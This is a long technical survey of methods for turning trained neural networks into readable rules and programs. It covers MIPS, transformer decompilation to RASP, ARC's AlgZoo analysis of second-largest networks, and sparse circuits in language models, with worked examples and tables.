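Most trained units aren't simply on or off. If the unit uses a smooth S-shaped function from 0 to 1, a total of 2.1 gives 0.89 and a total of -0.5 gives 0.38, while the rule gives 1 and 0. These differences feed into the next layer, so replacing units with rules that each look right can still change the network's answer.

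Towell and Shavlik used the KBANN approach, which, as *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* explains, starts from a set of approximately correct rules and builds a network whose connections follow the dependencies among those rules. The hidden units therefore begin with a meaning, and several conditions in the same rule can begin with similar weights, an advantage that most people interpreting a network don't have. Training then corrects the network, and MofN turns it back into rules. Nothing in particular leads a network trained from random weights to form groups of similar weights, although a penalty like Nowlan and Hinton's, which pulls weights into clusters, could encourage them.

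In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik report that on DNA problems from molecular biology, the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks they came from. In the 1993 tests, they found the rules better than those produced by methods that edit the starting rules directly or by earlier ways of extracting rules from networks. Similar accuracy does not show how often the rules and the network give the same answer, and the rules describe an altered network, with averaged weights, some connections removed and retrained biases.

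### From a recurrent network to Python

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated every step from training a small recurrent network to turning it into a Python program, using a method they call mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis (MIPS). One part of each network computes the new hidden values from the old ones and the current input, and the other computes the output from the hidden values.

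For each task, MIPS first searches for the smallest network that can learn the task perfectly. It trains five networks at each size it tries and tests them on 65,536 examples. Even the smallest network's weights usually look random, so MIPS then puts them into a standard form.

When the hidden values pass from step to step without a ReLU, any invertible matrix can replace the diagonal matrix D in the rescaling formulas for recurrent networks, so MIPS can mix the hidden values together as well as rescale them. It uses this freedom to make W, the matrix of weights between hidden units, as nearly diagonal as it can, so that the hidden values affect one another as little as possible. It then simplifies the input weights and removes constants that the network doesn't need. None of these steps changes the function the network computes. Finally, it rounds every weight that is within 0.01 of an integer,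 which would turn 0.9973 into 1 and -0.0021 into 0.

One of the test tasks shows how much the standard form helps. The network reads a list of numbers and outputs the sum of the last five. Without the standard form, MIPS produced a program with this loop, where x is the current input and the output uses the new value of d:

```
next_a = -b + c + 190
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
next_c = b - e + 8
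next_d = -b + e - x + 472
next_e = a + b - e - 187

y = -d + 483
```

The starting values are a = 198, b = -11, c = -3, d = 483 and e = 0. If the first input is 7, the new d is 11 + 0 - 7 + 472 = 476, and the output is 483 - 476 = 7, as it should be. The program is correct at every later step too, but it is hard to see why. With the standard form, MIPS produced this one:

```
next_a = x
next_b = a
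next_c = b
next_d = c
next_e = d

y = a + b + c + d + e
```

The five variables hold the last five inputs, each passing its value along at every step, and the output adds them up.

### Finding the integers inside the hidden values

A network with rounded weights can still have hidden values such as 1.7 and 3.2. MIPS runs the training examples through the network, collects the hidden values, and looks for a simple code to represent them. Suppose a single hidden unit only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values equal 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and the program can store 1, 2, 4 or 5 instead. With several hidden units, MIPS looks for a tilted and stretched grid of points on which the hidden values lie.

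On other tasks the hidden values gather into a few tight clusters. A network that adds two binary numbers, one pair of digits at a time, has four clusters, one for each possible value of two bits. To assign a pair of bits to each cluster, MIPS tries all 24 possible labellings and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. This is practical only for a few bits, because three bits have 40,320 labellings and four have about 21 trillion.

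Once the hidden values are bits or integers, a finite table can list the network's next state for each state and input. MIPS then looks for a short formula that reproduces the table. For integers it first tries a weighted sum with whole-number coefficients, and if that fails it searches through more complicated formulas. For the binary adder, with c and d as the current digits, it found

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
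next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

The symbol ^ means XOR, so the output digit, a, is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. The carry is b. This is the addition method taught in school, which Lan and colleagues also found with a genetic search. Primozic's adder, which receives all the digits at once, used waves instead.

Michaud and colleagues also used a verification tool to prove that the program adds binary numbers of any length. The proof covers only the program, not the network. The network's hidden values are not exact integers, so small errors could in principle build up on very long inputs until its answer differs from the program's.

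### Where MIPS fails

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. Every network in the benchmark had 100% accuracy, because Michaud and colleagues discarded the tasks that their networks could not learn. In the other 30 tasks, MIPS therefore failed to extract a correct program from a network that worked. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that tried to guess each program from examples, solved 30 tasks. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

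| Kind of task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a number from up to 5 steps back | all | none |
| Sum the last few numbers | all, from 2 to 7 numbers | none |
| Add two numbers digit by digit | base 2 | bases 3 to 7 |
| Keep a running sum modulo n | n = 3 | n = 4 to 8 |
| Parity of the last few bits | last 2 and last 3 | last 4 |
| Track the minimum, maximum or most common number so far | none | all |
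| Simulate a moving object | free motion, gravity, spring | magnetic field |

Two problems account for many of the failures. In the first, the hidden values nearly form a grid, but noise or the network's nonlinear parts put a few of them in the wrong place. This happened in a task that asks for the difference between the absolute values of two consecutive numbers. The resulting table has a few wrong integers, so no simple formula fits it, though a person can often still guess the rule from the table. Michaud and colleagues write that many of the failed tasks only just failed.

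The second problem is that a network can store information in a continuous quantity. The networks that find the most common number so far do this, and rounding their hidden values to integers destroys information they use. No choice of rounding threshold would make the method work in its current form for such a network.

Where MIPS succeeds, the program comes fairly directly from the trained network. The standard form is exact apart from tiny roundings, and the tables record the network's states. But the network is the smallest one found, and it was sometimes trained with a light L1 penalty to make the grid easier to detect. A larger network trained on the same task might work differently.

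### Rewriting a transformer as a program

In a transformer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and small feed-forward networks called MLPs then process each position separately. RASP is a programming language with operations that correspond to these parts. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, designed a version of it into which they could translate small trained transformers. It has four main operations:

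| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| select | scores how strongly each position should attend to each earlier one |
| aggregate | takes a weighted average over those positions |
| element-wise operation | applies a function at each position separately |
| project | turns a variable into scores for the possible answers |

One of their transformers finds the most frequent symbol in a string. Its extracted program has three lines:

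```
a1         = aggregate(all positions equally, token)
logits     = project(a1)
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

The variable "token" is a list with a 1 for the symbol at that position and 0 for every other symbol. Averaging these lists gives each symbol's share. For the string b a b c, ignoring the markers at its ends, the shares are ¼ for a, ½ for b and ¼ for c. The projection passes these shares on as scores, so b scores highest, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities without changing their order.

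The translation begins with a program that is exact but far too long. The outputs of a transformer's parts are hard to tell apart once the model has added them together, so the program gives each path through the network its own variable. With four attention heads per layer, every layer multiplies the number of variables by about ten, and each head in the next layer needs a line for every pair of variables. A one-layer network becomes 56 lines, and a four-layer network becomes 16,201,616 lines. Simplification reduced both to the three-line program above.

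Exactness also depends on changing how the original network rescales its internal values. Transformers do this repeatedly, using a factor that depends on the input, and the same kind of step can cause apparent self-repair. Huang and colleagues replace this factor with a learned constant. If no constant keeps the network's answers nearly the same, the method stops.

The simplification then has three parts:

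1. They learn masks that remove connections while keeping the output probabilities close to the original's. In place of a removed signal they put a constant, which they also learn, so that the damage is as small as possible.
2. They try to replace each MLP that takes several inputs with separate ones that take a single input each, and then to replace those with known functions, such as one that keeps only the largest entry of a list.
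3. They try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple patterns, such as "attend to the position just before this one". Where no pattern fits, they push the numbers towards zeros and integers.

Writing out millions of lines would cause a memory problem, so they first remove large groups of connections together and then write out individual lines only for what is left.

### What the transformer programs do

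The program for copying a list of distinct numbers combines two attention steps. The network reads a list such as 14, 23, 6, 9, followed by a separator, and must then write the list again. The first step records, at each position, which number came just before. If the network has just written 23, the second step finds the earlier position whose recorded predecessor is 23, which is the position of the 6, and copies the 6 to the output. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models, and here the method recovered it automatically.

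A third program checks strings of brackets that may be nested at most four deep. Its attention step computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. Since the marker occurs exactly once, its share reveals the length of the string, and the next step can compare counts:

```
"(" may come next if   #open - #close < 4
")" may come next if   #open > #close
the string may end if  #open = #close
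```

After four opening brackets, the shares are 4/5 for the brackets and 1/5 for the marker. The difference between the shares of opening and closing brackets is then four times the marker's share, so another opening bracket is not allowed. Long strings are harder for the network because it works with shares, and one extra bracket changes the difference by 1/5 here but by only 1/100 when there are 100 symbols.

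Some of the extracted programs are harder to read. Known patterns replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLPs. The rest remain tables or functions that a person has to inspect. For sorting, people worked out by looking at a table of attention scores that it favours the smallest number larger than the current one.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Huang and colleagues report each program's accuracy on the task separately from its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the original network. A program counts as successful if its match accuracy is at least 90%. This is a strict standard because the program must agree with the network at every position on which the network was trained to answer. If a program differed from the network at one position in a thousand, independently, it would match on only about 90% of inputs with 100 such positions.

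Across the successful cases, both accuracies averaged 95%. They are close because most of these networks are nearly always right, so a program that matches them is right as well. The two accuracies could differ more for a network that makes many mistakes.

The networks trained on inputs of up to about 50 symbols. The researchers then tested them, and compared the programs with them, on inputs of up to 150. This table counts tasks by their best network:

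| Kind of task | Tasks | Network still works on longer inputs | Of those, turned into a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Deciding which symbols may come next in a formal language | 17 | 14 | 9 |

None of the six networks that failed on longer inputs yielded a program. Another five worked on longer inputs but did not yield one either, because the researchers could not replace the rescaling step with a constant.

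The connection between working on longer inputs and having a short program is strong but imperfect. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each algorithmic task, starting from different random weights. On one copying task, all ten worked on longer inputs, but only seven became programs. On another task, two became programs although none of the ten worked well on the longest inputs.

A network that fails on long inputs might also be hard to match because its behaviour there is erratic. To check this, the researchers took six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond it, and compared outputs only up to that length. Three of the six then passed the first stage of simplification, and the other three still did not. But a program that matches a network only on short inputs can't explain why the network fails on long ones.

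Each program describes an altered copy of the trained transformer, with constant rescaling factors, learned constants in place of removed signals, and sometimes newly fitted MLPs. These changes give the procedure some freedom to build its own solution. But if it could build a short program for any network, the same steps should also have succeeded on the networks that fail on longer inputs. Its failure on them is some evidence that the successful programs reflect what the original networks do.

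Training the same network again can give a different program. On the task of finding the most frequent symbol, ten networks had seven different sets of surviving connections but all gave the same program, because the program doesn't record which attention head does the computation. On the harder copying task, seven networks gave four different programs.

### A transformer built to become code

One can restrict what a transformer can learn, rather than simplify an ordinary one after training. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed the Discrete Transformer for this purpose in *Weights to Code*. Its internal values are separate named variables, and each layer adds new ones without overwriting existing ones. An attention head can only copy one value from one position, and each small MLP usually receives just two variables.

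Choosing which variable or position to use is an all-or-nothing decision, which gradient descent can't adjust gradually. The network therefore starts by spreading probability across the options and concentrates it during training. In the simplest version, an option with score s gets a probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where τ is the temperature. With two options scored 1 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.52 when τ is 10 and more than 0.9999 when τ is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues lower the temperature from 10 to 0.1 over training and also blend in a method that can make probabilities exactly 0, so each choice is nearly fixed by the end.

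After training, they convert each part into code separately. They test whether each attention head always attends to the position a fixed number of steps back, or to the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each MLP, they use a genetic search to look for a formula that fits its recorded inputs and outputs. They drop variables with very small weights in the output, then work backwards from the output and substitute the formulas they found.

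One network learned to output 1 when the current bit differs from the previous one. With coefficients shown to two decimal places, the extracted code is

```
V3     = (previous - 0.41) * (current - 0.41) * 3.57 - 0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*current + 0.10*previous + 0.07*previous
```

The previous bit appears twice in the last line because two attention heads fetch the same value. Multiplying everything out gives approximately

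```
output = 0.99*current + 0.99*previous - 2.00*current*previous + 0.006
```

For the four possible pairs of bits, this is 0.006, 0.995, 0.995 and -0.014, which round to 0, 1, 1 and 0. Rounding the coefficients gives current + previous - 2 × current × previous, an exact formula for XOR. The coefficients in the first version were not close to whole numbers because several parts each contributed part of the result, and they became so only after someone combined them. Rounding each coefficient in the first version would have given an output of only 0 or 1 times -V3, and the pattern would have been lost.

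Zhang and colleagues tested 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and the extracted programs were perfect on 20. Accuracy on the other four was 0.99 for binary addition, 0.98 for balanced brackets, 0.67 for division by 3 and 0.02 for motion in a magnetic field. MIPS solves binary addition perfectly. The method also handled five tasks, such as computing a moving average, that MIPS can't represent because they involve continuous quantities. The choice of tasks somewhat favoured the method, because it excluded rules that the formula search had no operations to express.

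Extra capacity made the programs longer without making them more accurate. A network with four layers, four heads and four MLPs per layer produced a 78-line program for adding the last two numbers. An L1 penalty on the output weights reduced the program to 22 lines, because the network no longer spread the same value over several heads.

These programs match the trained network except for small errors in the fitted formulas, but the network was designed to be readable. The design also affects what the network learns. To find the larger of two consecutive numbers, it normally used an MLP to compute previous + ReLU(current - previous). When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, it used an attention head that copies the larger number. Both programs are correct, but neither shows which method an ordinary transformer would use.

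### Integer weights that are hard to read

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a puzzle that gave people a complete neural network and asked them to work out what it did. The network took a piece of text as input and output 0 for almost anything a person typed. Someone had designed its weights by hand as integers, so they needed no rounding, but understanding the network still took long work.

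Small pieces of such a network are easy to read. If a and b are bits, integer weights can compute two basic logical operations:

```
a AND b = ReLU(a + b - 1)
a XOR b = a + b - 2*ReLU(a + b - 1)
```

The network was hard to understand because it chained a huge number of simple operations over many layers. Together they computed MD5, a standard function that turns any text into a 128-bit fingerprint, and the network then compared the result with one stored fingerprint. MD5 repeats a similar step 64 times, mixing the bits with logical operations, additions and shifts. A solver who reads a single unit can see that it computes, say, an XOR, but not why that XOR is there.

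MIPS's first program for the sum of five numbers has the same problem on a small scale: all of its constants are integers, but it is still hard to understand. A change of variables made that program readable. No such change would reveal a simple formula for MD5, so the useful step is to recognize the whole computation as a known algorithm. Automatic methods can do this only if their library contains the algorithm or parts from which it can be built.

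Someone who recognizes MD5 can predict the network's output for any text, which meets Sharkey and colleagues' standard for understanding the network. To find a text that makes the network output something other than 0, the solver still has to guess texts and test them, because no practical method is known for working backwards from an MD5 fingerprint to a text that produces it.

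## A worked case: recurrent networks of 10, 32 and 432 weights

The network in Jane Street's puzzle was hard to understand because its computation was so long, but a trained network with only a few hundred weights can also be hard to understand. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, and described its attempts to understand three of them completely. All three take a list of numbers, one at a time, and output the position of the second largest. For the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, -0.4, the correct output is 0, because the second largest number, 0.5, comes first and positions are counted from 0.

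The networks are recurrent, with ReLU units and no biases:

```
h(0)   = 0
h(t+1) = ReLU( W h(t) + U x_t )    for t = 0, 1, ..., n-1
scores = V h(n)
```

The list has n numbers, and the network has d hidden units. The matrix U holds one weight per hidden unit for the incoming number, W holds the d × d weights between hidden units, and V holds the n × d weights that turn the final hidden values into one score per position. The network's answer is the position with the highest score.

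| Length of list | Hidden units | Weights in U, W and V | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 hidden units) |

These accuracies are for lists of independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

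### Ten weights

With two numbers, the second largest is simply the smaller one. ARC first rescaled the two hidden units, which leaves the function unchanged, so that the weights in U became +1 and -1. The other weights then had this form:

```
U = [ +1 ]     W = [ -p   q ]     V = [ positive  negative ]
    [ -1 ]         [  r  -s ]         [ negative  positive ]

p and s are above 0 and at most 1
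q and r are at least 1
```

The hand-built version sets p, q, r and s to 1 and the weights in V to +1 or -1. It is short enough to prove correct. After the first number, the hidden values are ReLU(x0) and ReLU(-x0). One of them is always 0, and the first minus the second is always x0. The second step therefore gives

```
first unit:   ReLU( -ReLU(x0) + ReLU(-x0) + x1 ) = ReLU(x1 - x0)
second unit:  ReLU(  ReLU(x0) - ReLU(-x0) - x1 ) = ReLU(x0 - x1)
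```

By the same identity, the first of these minus the second is x1 - x0. That is the score for position 0, and the score for position 1 is its negative, x0 - x1. The score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 is then

```
(x0 - x1) - (x1 - x0) = 2(x0 - x1)
```

This is positive exactly when x1 is the smaller number, so the network is right on every pair of unequal numbers.

The hand-built network is an idealization that satisfies the same inequalities as the trained one. It need not be the nearest simple network to the trained one, because ARC's analysis only places the trained recurrent weights in ranges. For example, suppose p and s are 0.4, q and r are 1.6, and the weights in V are +1 and -1. That network also makes no errors. Rounding its weights to the nearest whole numbers changes 0.4 to 0 and 1.6 to 2, which gives another network that makes no errors but has a different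 W from the hand-built one.

### Where the error of 1 in 13,000 comes from

The trained network can go wrong only when the two numbers are nearly equal. Suppose x0 is positive. After both numbers, the hidden values are

```
k1 = ReLU(x1 - p*x0)
k2 = ReLU(r*x0 - x1)
```

The score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 is B × k2 - A × k1, where A and B are positive numbers that come from V. If x1 is larger than r × x0, only k1 is active and the difference is negative, which is right. If x1 is smaller than p × x0, only k2 is active and the difference is positive, which is also right. Between those limits both units are active, and the difference is

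```
(B*r + A*p)*x0 - (A + B)*x1
```

The two coefficients have to be equal for the answer to be right all the way up to a tie. Training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. A similar condition applies when x0 is negative. This problem doesn't arise in the hand-built network, because p and r are both 1 and its two units are never active together.

We can calculate the error rate from the small mismatch. The network should switch its answer along the line x1 = x0, but it switches along a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. Near a slope of 1, that difference rotates the line by half as much, 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong in the two thin wedges between these lines, one for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, which together cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π. All directions are equally likely for these inputs, and with no biases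 only the direction affects the answer, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured.

Finding this error rate by running the network on random inputs would take tens of thousands of runs. The documentation of candle-mi, a software library that can load the AlgZoo networks, lists the accuracy of a ten-weight network as 100% on 10,000 samples. A network that errs once in 13,000 inputs has a 46% chance of getting all 10,000 right.

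### What ARC counts as an explanation

ARC calls the calculation above a mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights. Counting correct answers on random inputs is not mechanistic, because it relies on untested inputs resembling the tested ones. In a 2026 overview of ARC's work, one of its researchers rules out the same kind of assumption about the parts of a network. For example, if two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 examples, that is not enough for a mechanistic estimate to treat them as doing so in general. The researcher admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

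ARC considers a network's good performance explained when we have a good mechanistic estimate of that performance. We can always make a crude estimate. For example, without looking at any weights, we could guess that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore grades estimates, and does so in two ways.

A mechanistic estimate has to be at least as accurate as random sampling without using more computation. Testing the 432-weight network on 10,000 random lists would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. This would take about 29 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does very quickly. An estimate for a single network could be right by luck, so ARC adds noise to the weights to make many variants and averages the squared error over them.

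The other is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduced in 2024. It asks how surprising the network's behaviour still is once we have the explanation:

```
total surprise = surprise of the explanation
               + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation
```

Both parts are measured in bits. A yes-or-no check that could equally have gone the other way counts as one bit. The 2024 example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, the surprise is 256 bits, the same as for 256 coin flips that all land the same way. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit. Since an OR gate outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, the remaining surprise falls to about 106 bits, for a total of 107. One half of the circuit is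 also the exact negation of the other half, and anything OR its negation is true. Checking all the gates for this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

The two parts correspond to the network and the corrections in Bob's message to Alice. A long lookup table is also acceptable under this rule if no other explanation has a lower total.

For the ten-weight network, ARC counts the bits like this:

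| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Sign of each of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each weight in W is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in the four regions away from a tie | 4 |
| That the coefficients match to 1 part in 2^11 in the two regions near a tie | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The third row seems to count a comparison twice. When there is no tie, only one unit is active, and the ratio of the two coefficients is just one of the weights in W, whose comparison with 1 is already included in the second row. The total could be 36, but this hardly affects the argument.

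ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select it. It argues that 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to bring the nearly tied coefficients that close together. This is a judgement, because nobody has measured how many bits of selection the training applied. The only firm upper limit on that number is the total size of the weights, which is 320 bits if each of the ten weights takes 32.

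### Thirty-two weights

Checking the regions one by one worked for the ten-weight network because it had only six. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list. In the 432-weight network, each of 16 units can be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2^160 combinations, although many can't occur. At one bit per region, checking even 14,000 regions would make an explanation longer than the 13,824 bits that the weights occupy at 32 bits each.

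ARC considered a purely region-by-region explanation inadequate even for the 32-weight network, which finds the second largest of three numbers. Its researchers instead used approximate symmetries, in which parts of the network behave almost alike, to reduce the number of separate calculations. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of random sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network but is less sure than it is for the 10-weight network.

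The analysis again led to a hand-built network. It is 99.99% accurate and the trained network is 98.5% accurate, so the two must disagree on at least 1.49% of lists.

### A running maximum in two neurons

For the 432-weight network, ARC looked for small groups of hidden units, or neurons, that receive almost nothing from the rest. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 form such a group. Their incoming weights are all close to 0, +1 or -1. If we drop the ones near 0 and read the others as exactly +1 or -1, we get

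```
n2(t+1) = ReLU( n2(t) + n4(t) )
n4(t+1) = ReLU( x_t - n2(t) - n4(t) )
```

Write m(t) for the sum n2(t) + n4(t). Hidden values are never negative, so the first line just says that n2(t+1) = m(t). The second gives the amount by which the new number exceeds m(t), or 0 if it doesn't. Adding the two lines,

```
m(t+1) = m(t) + ReLU( x_t - m(t) ) = max( m(t), x_t )
```

Since m starts at 0, it is the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds this maximum one step late, and neuron 4 holds the latest increase.

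MIPS failed on every task that involved tracking a maximum. But here, once we know which neurons to look at together, the rule is short enough to read from five weights near ±1, four in W and one in U.

 

### Three more neurons

Neurons 6, 7 and 1 take their input almost entirely from this pair and from one another:

```
n6(t+1) = ReLU( n2(t) - x_t )
n7(t+1) = ReLU( n2(t) + n4(t) - x_t )
n1(t+1) = ReLU( n2(t) + n4(t) + n6(t) - n7(t) - x_t )
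```

We can read them using the identity ReLU(a - b) = max(a, b) - b. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far, including the newest, minus the newest. Neuron 6 does the same with the late maximum from neuron 2, so its maximum leaves out the number just before the newest. In neuron 1, the terms n6(t) - n7(t) convert the full maximum into one that leaves out one number, which by then is two places before the newest.

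Here are the values for the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, -0.4:

| After reading | n2 | n4 | n6 | n7 | n1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| -0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Adding the newest number, -0.4, to the last three entries of the bottom row gives 1.2, 1.2 and 0.5. These are, in order, the maximum without 0.3, the maximum of the whole list, and the maximum without 1.2. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

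ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. The ten values determine where the largest number is and how large the second largest is, but generally not where the second largest is, so a network needs other information to give the answer.

### Where the reading stops

The five neurons have 85 incoming weights. In this reading, 15 of them count as +1 or -1 and the other 70 count as 0. The network's remaining 347 weights include all those that feed the other eleven neurons and the 160 that produce the scores. Most of those eleven neurons have many substantial connections, so there is no small group to isolate.

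The approximations also get worse for neurons that depend on other neurons. Suppose the two weights into neuron 2 were 0.98 instead of 1, and the first of ten numbers were 2. If no later number exceeded the stored maximum, it would shrink by 2% at each of the next nine steps and end at about 1.67 instead of 2. This error would carry over to neurons 6, 7 and 1, which would add errors of their own. ARC has not worked out how much such errors affect the accuracy.

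The hand-built network does the task well but may do it differently from the trained network, so it doesn't complete the explanation of the trained one. It has 22 hidden neurons, while the trained network has 16, and ARC could not match most of those 16 to any of the 22. ARC considers its explanation incomplete because it has not produced an adequate mechanistic estimate of the 95.3% accuracy, and it has offered this as an open challenge.

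### Attempts by other readers

Some readers attempted the challenge in the comments on ARC's post. One found that the signals neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the other neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. R² was 0.992 overall, but nearer 0.95 on some subsets. ARC's interpretation predicts a formula of this kind for neuron 6, which it takes to receive the largest number so far, or the second largest if the largest came just before the newest number. The commenter could only partly explain how the weights produce the pattern, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

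Keane, another commenter, switched off parts of the network and found that almost every ablation hurt accuracy dramatically. This suggests that few whole neurons can be pruned, although many individual weights may still be removable. Ablating one neuron at a time can also miss neurons that compensate for each other. The candle-mi library includes a test that removes two neurons together and compares the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

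Keane also set every number in the list to 0 except the two largest, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its errors depend on the other eight numbers. With two nonzero numbers, the pattern of active neurons is quite stable, so the steps after the second number combine into a single matrix. Keane found that two or three directions in the hidden values account for most of the variation in the scores, and that the network behaves quite differently depending on which of the two numbers comes first. This simplification describes inputs on which the network makes no mistakes, so it can't by itself explain the 4.7% error rate on ordinary lists.

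Someone replied asking Keane to turn the argument into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane answered with the matrix analysis but wasn't sure it met the request.

ARC's own later results concern untrained networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method that estimates the average output of a wide random network more accurately than sampling, without running the network. Random networks are simpler because they have no learned structure to explain, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* notes. ARC expects trained networks to be much harder. The 2026 overview says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of using a network's structure to improve an estimate.

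Even a successful explanation might not be readable by a person. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC imagines an explanation written in a formal language for an algorithm to use instead of a human. It could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible.

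## Removing weights from language models

ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 weights, and even a small language model has tens of millions. Most of these weights also take part in several unrelated computations, so few can be removed without affecting the output on some inputs. Researchers have therefore changed either how they train the model or what they treat as a removable part.

### Superposition

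In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a network keeps track of, such as whether a text is in French. A language model seems to track far more features than it has hidden units. It can do this by storing each feature as a combination of hidden values and letting the combinations overlap, which researchers call superposition. Here is an invented case with three features and only two hidden values:

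| Feature present | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| computer code | -0.5 | 0.87 |
| a number | -0.5 | -0.87 |

A later unit can detect French by computing ReLU(h1), which is 1 for French and 0 for code or a number. If a French text contains a number, the hidden values add up to (0.5, -0.87), and the unit outputs 0.5 instead of 1. The overlap does little harm if the features rarely occur together.

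But any weight applied to h1 now affects all three features. For example, a unit that detects code can compute ReLU(-0.5h1 + 0.87h2). Deleting the -0.5 lowers its response to code alone from 1 to 0.76 and raises its response to code in a French text from 0.5 to 0.76. Someone who tested the deletion only on code without French would miss the second change.

Researchers have not settled how badly this tangles ordinary models. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons are as sparse a set of units for tracing circuits as those from sparse autoencoders. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to rewrite a layer's values as a longer list with few active entries. The result concerns neurons, though, and a neuron that is easy to interpret can still have thousands of weights.

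### Training a model with few connections

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, discourage superposition by leaving the model few connections. After each ordinary training update, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They start by keeping all the weights, then gradually lower the share they keep to its final level over the first half of training. A weight's size is a poor guide to its importance in a finished network, but here the remaining weights can adjust after every cut, and a deleted weight can return if a later update makes it large enough.

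They can also make the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, which gives it more units to spread its features across and fewer connections per unit.

To find the circuit for one task, they prune the trained model further. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. Each removable part, called a node, is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a channel through which a layer reads or writes the model's running totals. They train a mask for each node by gradient descent, with a penalty for every node kept. The masks are always exactly 0 or 1, which avoids the damage that rounding fractional masks can do. They freeze each removed node at its average value over the training text.

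The usual target loss of 0.15 means giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. At any given loss, the circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those from a dense model that predicts Python about equally well.

### How one model closes a quotation mark

In one task, the model has to close a string in code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps.

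First, an early layer computes two signals at each position. One is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. The other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.

Second, an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. An attention head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can look at. It then averages the values, giving each position a share proportional to e^(query × key). Here the query is a positive constant, the key is the first signal and the value is the second. Suppose query × key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other positions. The opening mark's share is then

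```
e^5 / (e^5 + 9) = 148.4 / 157.4 = 0.94
```

If the type is +1 for a double mark, -1 for a single mark, and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.94 or -0.94. The sign determines which closing mark gets the higher score.

Gao and colleagues found that the model could still do the task when they froze every node outside a circuit at its average value, but performance fell sharply when they removed only the circuit's nodes.

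The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses only 9 of them. The circuit explains what these parts do for this task, but the other 32 connections may serve different purposes elsewhere. Some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others don't.

### Predicting the full model's mistakes

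The circuit for closing nested lists gives stronger evidence because it led to predictions about the unpruned model. This circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

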